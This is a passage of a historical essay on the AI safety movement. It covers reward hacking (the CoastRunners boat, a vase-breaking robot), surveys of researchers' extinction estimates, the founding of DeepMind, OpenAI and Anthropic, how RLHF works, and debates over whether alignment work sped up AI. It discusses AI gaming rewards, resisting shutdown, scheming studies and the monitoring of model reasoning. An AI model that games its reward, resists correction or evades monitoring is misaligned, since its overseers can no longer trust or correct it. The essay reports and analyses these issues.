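In the first two cases the designer has written down the wrong goal. In the third, the designer knows the right goal but can't check it often enough. In the last two the goal is right, and the trouble comes from how the robot learns or from the limits of what it has learned.

The vase example is a small version of the paperclip argument. A designer who rewards the robot only for moving a box implicitly tells it that nothing else in the room matters. Penalising it for breaking the vase helps only until it meets a different fragile object, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty. The simplest would grow as the room moved further from its initial state, but a robot with that penalty would try to stop all change, including changes made by people. A better version compares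 the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, although doing nothing is unsafe if the robot is holding a heavy box. They also considered penalising influence itself, using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information a robot's actions carry about what happens next. But by this measure a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, since the robot can only press it or not.

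None of these proposals solved the problem, but a graduate student could build a small simulated world to test any one of them and find out where it failed, which nobody could have done with Bostrom's argument.

A famous real example of reward hacking soon followed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The engineers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

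The agent was very good at getting points, and getting better at it would not have made it try to win the race. This was a visible example of the orthogonality thesis, and it involved no malice or anything resembling a mind. The post also suggested remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people rate its behaviour. The second grew into RLHF, the method that later made chatbots usable.

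The five problems spread well beyond the movement. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) adopted the whole list for programs that evolve by mutation and selection, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used it, including the cleaning robot. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, opens with the boat and examines when a designer can safely replace the true goal with a measurable stand-in. It calls the pair "unhackable" if improving the stand-in can never make the true result worse. The paper proves that if an agent may follow any policy, including ones that involve chance, a pair is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it ranks every outcome the same and is useless as a goal. Safe pairs do exist if the choice of policies is narrower. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*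 (Laidlaw, 2025) also opens with the boat, and proposes keeping an agent close to a known pattern of behaviour while it pursues the stand-in.

Translating the movement's concerns into machine learning problems brought in experiments, theorems and many new researchers, but it dropped part of the original message. OpenAI's staff could see the boat going round in circles and change the reward, whereas the movement mainly feared a system that understands what its makers want, pursues something else, and prevents them from correcting it. *Concrete Problems* touches on this only briefly, with a remark that whether a machine will let people shut it down is "an interesting problem in its own right". A researcher could spend a career on reward functions without considering whether AI might end human control, and many presumably have. The word "safety" also came to cover much ordinary reliability work,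 which any company would want for its products.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, now thinks the push to engage with machine learning on its own terms was a significant mistake, including his own part in it. He argues, roughly, that the movement gave up its own concepts to win over sceptics when it should have been developing them. But those concepts had gone untested for more than a decade, and it is hard to see how anyone would have tested them without learning systems.

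The six researchers who wrote the paper had not necessarily given up the larger fear either. One of them, Paul Christiano, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Another, John Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development.

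### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Within a few weeks, two of the three founders of deep learning said publicly that they were frightened.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak about the danger without worrying about the effect on the company. He had believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He changed his mind partly because, after spending much of his career trying to make computers learn more like brains, he had come to suspect that digital systems learn in a better way. A thousand identical copies of a model can each study different material and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do.

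Bengio had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has said that he read Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) some years earlier and did not take it to heart. After ChatGPT he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years, and turned his research towards safety.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did hundreds of other researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not.

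The 2015 letter had avoided the word "extinction", which was central to this one, so the statement marks a change in what an eminent researcher could say without embarrassment. Its brevity made it easier to sign. Because it gave no probability, described no mechanism and asked for no particular policy, somebody who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign in good conscience.

### What the surveys found

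Signatures come from people who choose to sign, so they don't reveal what the typical researcher thinks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried to find out by sending surveys to everyone who published at leading machine learning conferences in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016.

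One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), these range from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

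| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" result | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

AI Impacts also asks directly for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gives each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for two versions, one without a deadline and one limited to the next hundred years. It was 10% for the third, which covered only cases where the disaster came about because people could not control AI. These medians are inconsistent, since a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different people answered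 each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but evidently the wording can double the median answer. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good results from AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance.

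The surveys have drawn heavy criticism, some of it from people who care about safety. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, who signed the 2015 letter but declined to take part. He objected that the questions focus on how much to worry rather than on analysing particular risks. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked people to speculate about extinction without saying how it would happen. Others suspect that worried people are more likely to reply.

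AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the last point well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed activists can't be producing the result. But if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same number as everyone else, 5% may just be what people write down to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

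The forecasts of dates are even less reliable. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. The survey went to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024, and 4,260 replies were analysed. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs, and 87% of the sample thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The response rate was low. The published figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the replies analysed come from about 4% of the people invited.

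The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, or even 10%, and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about the alignment or control of advanced AI. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment together cover at most about 10% of replies, as many as malicious use but far fewer than the quarter that mentioned some form of misuse or careless use. The survey is strong evidence that existential risk was a priority for only a minority of researchers in 2024.

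Few researchers knew the movement's theory well. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea on which the case for those risks largely rests. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. The low familiarity with instrumental convergence also fits how the argument was presented to the field, since *Concrete Problems* taught researchers about reward hacking and left instrumental convergence mostly to philosophers.

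Concern did not turn into much research either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers were on safety, though the number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. Some branches have since grown very fast. By a keyword count, the number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

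Opinion may have moved a long way in 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People can want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction, so this figure isn't comparable with the 5%. The movement's leaders remain far more pessimistic than the field was when AI Impacts last reported. The 59 leaders who answered a survey in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

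### Persuasion or ChatGPT?

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad result in 2016, in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and in the autumn of 2023, after it. These figures don't fit the idea that advocates argued in vain for years until ChatGPT convinced everybody. In 2016, many researchers thought of people who discussed the subject in public as cranks. Apparently a good part of the field had been willing to acknowledge the risk in surveys all along, and what changed was whether they thought it worth talking about.

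The expected date did move earlier, by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by another thirteen in 2023. That made it harder for researchers to leave the problem to somebody else on the grounds that such machines would arrive late in their careers or after them.

Answers to another question in the same surveys favour the advocates. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, but only to 70% in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT, in the years of *Concrete Problems*, the Asilomar principles and the first workshops. Those years also brought AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players, the language model GPT-3 and much bad publicity about biased algorithms. The question defined safety research broadly enough to include work on any of these. Advocacy probably explains some of the rise, but nobody can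 say how much.

Bengio's case suggests how the two causes worked together. He had known the argument for years but did not act on it until he saw what a chatbot could do. By then, Russell and others had already explained what might go wrong, and an organisation was ready to collect his signature. Without the movement, some researchers would surely have reached similar fears on their own, as Wiener and Good did in the 1960s, but probably later and in a less organised way. They seem unlikely to have issued a joint statement six months after ChatGPT.

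The same thing has since happened with Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea was abstract and futuristic "until recently". He thinks it has become plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods. Advocates had been making the argument since 2000, and their reasoning had hardly changed.

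### The sceptics

LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook (now Meta) for many years, has made the best-known case against the fear. He argues that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. People have it because their ancestors lived in groups and competed for rank, and a machine will have it only if somebody builds it in. In a public exchange in 2019, Russell replied that a machine could have reason to resist being switched off without any such wish, because a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it is off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a bare goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct any fault they noticed. He compares AI with jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement without anyone first producing a theory of safe jets.

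The CoastRunners example supports both sides. OpenAI's engineers were competent and still chose a goal that rewarded the wrong thing, but they noticed the mistake and it did no harm. The two sides disagree about whether the makers of a very capable system would also have the chance to notice a mistake and try again. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for that, and the movement's pessimists don't.

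He has also long maintained that language models are a dead end, since they learn from text and lack even a cat's understanding of the physical world. Many researchers had similar doubts. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The systems that Conitzer describes have made this part of the case much weaker than it looked in 2023. The argument about motives doesn't depend on it and remains unresolved.

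A different objection concerns the evidence. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that a close-knit group who expect AI to go rogue may make the same mistake. It still treats the risk as serious, and calls for stricter experiments.

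O'Donovan and colleagues make the broadest criticism. They think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In their reading, most researchers regard AI as a normal technology whose harms come from the way people use it. This was a fair description of their sample in 2024, but the visible abilities of AI systems have changed a great deal since then, and researchers' views may have changed too.

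Researchers still disagree about the risk. The argument over how plausible the disaster scenarios are has become more heated since several executives endorsed a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities about AI that improves itself. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be, when it might arrive, and whether an intelligence explosion was possible.

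## Did the movement help to start the race it feared?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of circles of people who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic. In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic and had an interest in spreading the responsibility, but he was right at least about DeepMind.

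The movement could have sped up AI in two ways. Its members helped to found and finance companies, and its researchers developed methods that made AI systems worth paying for.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which most investors and scientists then considered a crank's ambition. Legg was an early reader of LessWrong and had given talks about the dangers of AGI, as his former colleague Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* (2026). In the summer of 2010, Legg and Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit hoping to meet Peter Thiel, who helped to pay for it. After Yudkowsky introduced them, Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to Thiel about chess instead of asking for money right away. This got them a proper meeting, and Thiel invested. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested. Musk later said he had wanted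 to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit.

DeepMind needed investors who already believed that AGI was possible, and in 2010 the Summit was one of the few places to find them. The movement's warning that AGI could be dangerous had less effect. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, which seems to have met only once.

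Legg later started a safety team at DeepMind and a secretive group working directly on AGI, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". According to Ngo, both struggled to recruit because few of DeepMind's scientists took AGI seriously in 2018. In a comment on Ngo's essay, someone who worked in DeepMind's communications department at the time says that staff coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism.

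### OpenAI

Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because Google owned DeepMind. Their early emails became public after Musk sued the company in 2024. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed, and in February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

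The emails are good evidence that Musk was frightened. They are weaker evidence about Altman, who was seeking help from a rich man known to fear AI and would have made the same arguments whether or not he believed them. The plan had an obvious weakness even if he was sincere, because entering a race out of distrust for the leader gives the leader a reason to go faster.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. Within weeks, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, privately told Musk and other founders that openness helped with recruitment for now, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AGI, and Musk agreed.

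By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company and own a majority of its shares. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI. They had started OpenAI to prevent anyone from having such control. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and did not mention the quarrel. A year later it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

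### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other member, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, which supplied the money, noted that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art" in AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to benefit mainly from the partnership, through which it could influence how OpenAI approached safety. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

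The grant drew immediate criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that OpenAI needed the money, because its backers had announced $1 billion in pledges, and concluded that OpenAI was getting an endorsement as a safety project. A later online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, partly supports him. One participant recalls that Altman's attitude was more "hey would you like to join in on this?" than an attempt to sell a seat.

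But the money mattered more than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI eventually received well under a fifth of the announced pledges, and it spent only about $32 million in 2017, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of its costs. The grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, which came 15 months earlier, but it probably helped OpenAI grow between then and Microsoft's investment, which made the grant trivial by comparison. Young people in the movement could also reasonably take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work.

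It is hard to know what Karnofsky achieved on the board. A commenter in the online discussion of the board seat credited him with keeping room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He left in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year.

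### Anthropic

The competitor was Anthropic. Dario Amodei had led much of OpenAI's work on larger language models, including training GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. He argued that safety research needed strong models to work on. He and several colleagues came to distrust OpenAI's leadership, left around the end of 2020, and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company that would put safety first.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022. His companies supplied about $500 million of that, more than the $330 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety between 2016 and 2023. The money was an investment rather than a donation, and the administrators of the bankrupt FTX later sold the shares at a large profit. Still, the largest sum that anyone connected to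 the movement had yet spent in the name of AI safety went to a company that built frontier models.

Anthropic's founders argued that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that a careful company at the frontier could study the best models and set an example for its rivals. The company showed some early restraint. According to Amodei, it had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. For a while it also gave people the impression that it would not release models more capable than its rivals'. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) dates the end of that informal policy to June 2024. Ngo complains that no employee publicly resigned over the change, and that Amodei is now racing to solve a problem he helped to create at OpenAI.

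Musk followed the same pattern again in 2023, when he founded xAI because he distrusted OpenAI.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure was supposed to guard against commercial pressure. The nonprofit's board controlled the profit-making arm and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of its six members, including Toner and Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned after five days, and Toner left the board.

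The affair was more complicated than a clash between safety and profit. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the other directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. A law firm that investigated for the new board found that the dismissal had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products. But directors overseeing safety depend on what the chief executive tells them. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, although the movement had obtained a board seat so that somebody could watch over major decisions of this kind.

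The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but he had the loyalty of the company that supplied the computers and of the staff, who were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Better directors might, for example, have published their evidence on the first day, but it isn't clear that this would have been enough. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* lists the political battles inside OpenAI and counts only two that the safety-minded side won, Musk's departure and the 2025 dispute over the company's restructuring. It attributes the second win to pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. The nonprofit gave up general control of the company but kept a special right to overrule it on safety and security.

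### How RLHF works

The charge that researchers helped to start the race is mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chatbot developers today use it in roughly these steps.

1. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. It can then continue a passage, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.
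2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the engineers train the model to imitate them.
3. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. The engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

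If the reward model scores answer A *d* points higher than answer B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained too hard to raise its reward score will produce bad answers that score well, much as OpenAI's boat scored points without finishing the race. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the answers drift away from what the model would have written before step 4.

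Christiano led much of the early work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that training a system on people's evaluations of its actions seemed the simplest plausible approach to alignment, since nobody could write down a formula for what people want. He expected it to run into trouble eventually, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and a capable system might behave well only until it was too late to correct it. He hoped to add remedies later, such as AI assistants to help the human judges. But these all required a machine to learn from a limited amount of expensive human judgement too, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought that was impractical.

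### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Legg, used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano had thought of using computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which completed its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind.

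Some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and the result, InstructGPT, appeared in January 2022. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Meanwhile John Schulman, who had helped to write "Concrete Problems", was building WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers him presenting it partly as alignment research, arguing that a model that could check facts would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. The web browsing was unreliable, but the question-and-answer format worked, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

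DeepMind followed a similar path. Hassabis had doubted that a system could become intelligent from text alone, and thought it would need experience of a physical or simulated world. Irving argued that people had already put their experience of the world into words. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led Sparrow, which added RLHF. Hassabis had expected the method to be too simple to work. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he said afterwards, in a remark quoted by Ngo. Anthropic used the same method to develop its own assistant. By the end of 2022, people who thought of themselves as alignment researchers had helped to build a chatbot at all three companies.

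### Ngo's charge

In August 2026 Ngo argued that alignment researchers had done much to advance AI's capabilities over the previous decade and comparatively little to make it safe. He called this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. The movement's stated goal had been to advance alignment faster than capabilities.

He is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that somebody could suddenly exploit. If computers keep getting cheaper while nobody works seriously on language models, whoever finally does can scale up very quickly, and the world has little time to react. On this view, it is safer to use up the easy progress early. Christiano made a similar argument about spending. If the largest training runs already cost $10 billion, there is less room for a sudden jump in spending than if they cost $1 billion.

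Ngo replies that people used this reasoning to defend speeding up whatever they were working on, and assumed that something else would slow progress later. Once other researchers had found reasons to speed up the other things too, nothing was left to slow it. He recalls hearing Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang in computing power. Ngo accepted this until he learned that Altman also wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

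A commenter on the essay defends a more careful version of the argument. He writes that everybody agreed work on capabilities would bring dangerous AI sooner, but that if it arrives while there are fewer chips, the last and most dangerous stretch of progress will be slower. This is coherent, and slower progress at the end could be very valuable. But the argument works only if early progress doesn't lead people to build many more chips, and ChatGPT set off the largest investment boom in the industry's history.

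Ngo is not certain that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and thinks nobody can reliably work that out. He complains that people who wanted prestige and influence found arguments for taking the jobs that offered them, and that their friends were too polite to object. He includes himself, having once voted down a post that criticised the movement's silence about the companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also withdrew his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, after readers showed him that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months.

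In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the London AI safety company Conjecture argues that a convincing case for advancing AI should not be enough to justify doing so. It points out that far more money and effort go into finding reasons to advance AI than into finding reasons for caution.

### What "alignment" came to mean

Alignment research was never sharply separate from capabilities research. *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if alignment means getting a system to do what its programmers want, a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and better aligned. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is misaligned in the same sense, and is also a bad product.

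Companies benefited from this overlap, whether or not they meant to. In Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021), researchers aimed to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that they had to invent the assistant before they could align it, and that they described building the predecessor of a commercial chatbot as tackling alignment directly. DeepMind likewise presented Sparrow as a way to improve alignment.

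The aim of making models "harmless" widened the meaning of "safety" further. Companies began to use the word for work that stopped their models from writing pornography, insulting people or spreading falsehoods. Ngo considers three of the six kinds of harm listed in an early Anthropic paper to be ideological, and regards such work as a form of political control. Many people would dispute that. A company that sells a chatbot to the public would want to block racist abuse whatever it called the work. But such work has little to do with whether people will be able to control a superhuman machine, and the shared label made it harder for donors and students to tell what they were supporting.

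The paper *Safetywashing* compared safety benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring progress, and found that scores on about half were highly correlated with general capability. On those tests, a company could report better "safety" simply by training a stronger model. The researchers summarise the paper in the discussion under Ngo's essay.

### Would others have done the same?

Christiano has long rejected the claim that his work on RLHF did much to start the race. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not the top ten. He guessed that it brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that crediting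 every important decision on this scale would add up to many times the progress that actually happened. He thought ChatGPT had surprised people because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed soon anyway.

They disagree partly about whether step 2 in the list above would have been enough without steps 3 and 4. Christiano believes that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well. Ngo cites the small InstructGPT model that beat one more than 100 times larger, and he says the larger model had already learned from written examples. In OpenAI's paper, though, the larger model is plain GPT-3, which had not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of written examples from the effect of ratings. OpenAI does report in the same paper that written examples improved the answers and that ratings improved them further. Ngo has accepted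 that the small model's advantage may be exaggerated, because OpenAI had trained it to please the kind of people who were judging it.

Christiano also argues that somebody else would have developed RLHF, and that Schulman's team in particular would have made something equally good without his work. This is plausible, but Schulman had helped to write the movement's best-known technical paper. Ngo similarly notes that the people most likely to release a chatbot if OpenAI didn't were at DeepMind and Anthropic, and that many of them were also supposed to be worried about AI. If each of them went ahead because the others would, they can't all use that as an excuse.

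Companies outside the movement were building chatbots too. Google announced LaMDA, a fluent chatbot, in May 2021. It trained LaMDA with human ratings but without reinforcement learning, and kept it from the public. Two of the engineers behind that line of work left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that chatbots would have arrived without alignment researchers. One participant in the discussion under Ngo's essay puts the movement's total effect at two to four years at most. That range is a guess, but it is more plausible than several decades or the estimate of a few days, which covers only Christiano's own work.

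Documents show that people from the movement introduced DeepMind to its first investor, financed Anthropic, and developed the training method behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google's AI. No document can show how much later the race would have started without the movement, or whether a later race would have been safer. It might have been worse if the people leading it had never heard of alignment.

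### What the companies' safety research bought

The answer depends partly on how much good the safety researchers did inside the AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI had about seven people on its team for aligning more capable systems, out of roughly 400 employees, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. That July it promised a new "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and he moved to Anthropic.

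Anthropic spent more of its effort on the subject, and even Ngo praises its early work on what happens inside neural networks. But he thinks the larger hope behind RLHF came to little, because the companies never developed a principled way for people to check the work of systems more capable than themselves. The companies increasingly used other AI systems to do the checking.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on that problem, replied under the essay. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and agreed that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change his own work. He also found the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". But he thinks Ngo assumes that the benefits were close to zero. He argues that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor,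 and they can help with research whose quality is hard to score. Marks thinks all of this could easily have gone worse. He also thinks progress in alignment will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults.

Ngo agrees that several things have gone better than he expected, but thinks most of that was luck. He compares the researchers to people who foresee the First World War and go to work on more accurate weapons to spare civilians. The weapons may be more accurate, but they may also attract so much money that the war gets bigger. Marks has an interest in the answer because he works for Anthropic, but he thinks somebody who wants to improve the world should almost never take a job speeding up their favourite AI company, and would usually do better at an independent research group or a government testing institute.

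Irving described the same conflict from experience. He wrote that safety research inside the companies both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he found the arguments for this work often correct but "uneasy to live in day to day". He left for the British government's AI Security Institute.

The people who stayed away also suffered for it. Jan Kulveit, who works with a small alignment research group in Prague, recalls in the same discussion that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and deliberately published none of them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff. A movement that rewards people for what they build will tend to end up with mostly people who build, and few who hold back findings as this group did.

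### The companies in 2026

By late 2026 AI was speeding up its own development at one of these companies. METR, an independent evaluator that began as a project at the research centre Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the change. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

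Anthropic is therefore the clearest case for both sides. Its founders started the company because they feared a race, and it may now be closer than any other to the self-improving AI that Good described. It also gave METR access to the evidence, but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. The report fits Ngo's account of what the companies have built. It also shows that they employ many people who worry about it, which is roughly what Anthropic's founders said they wanted.

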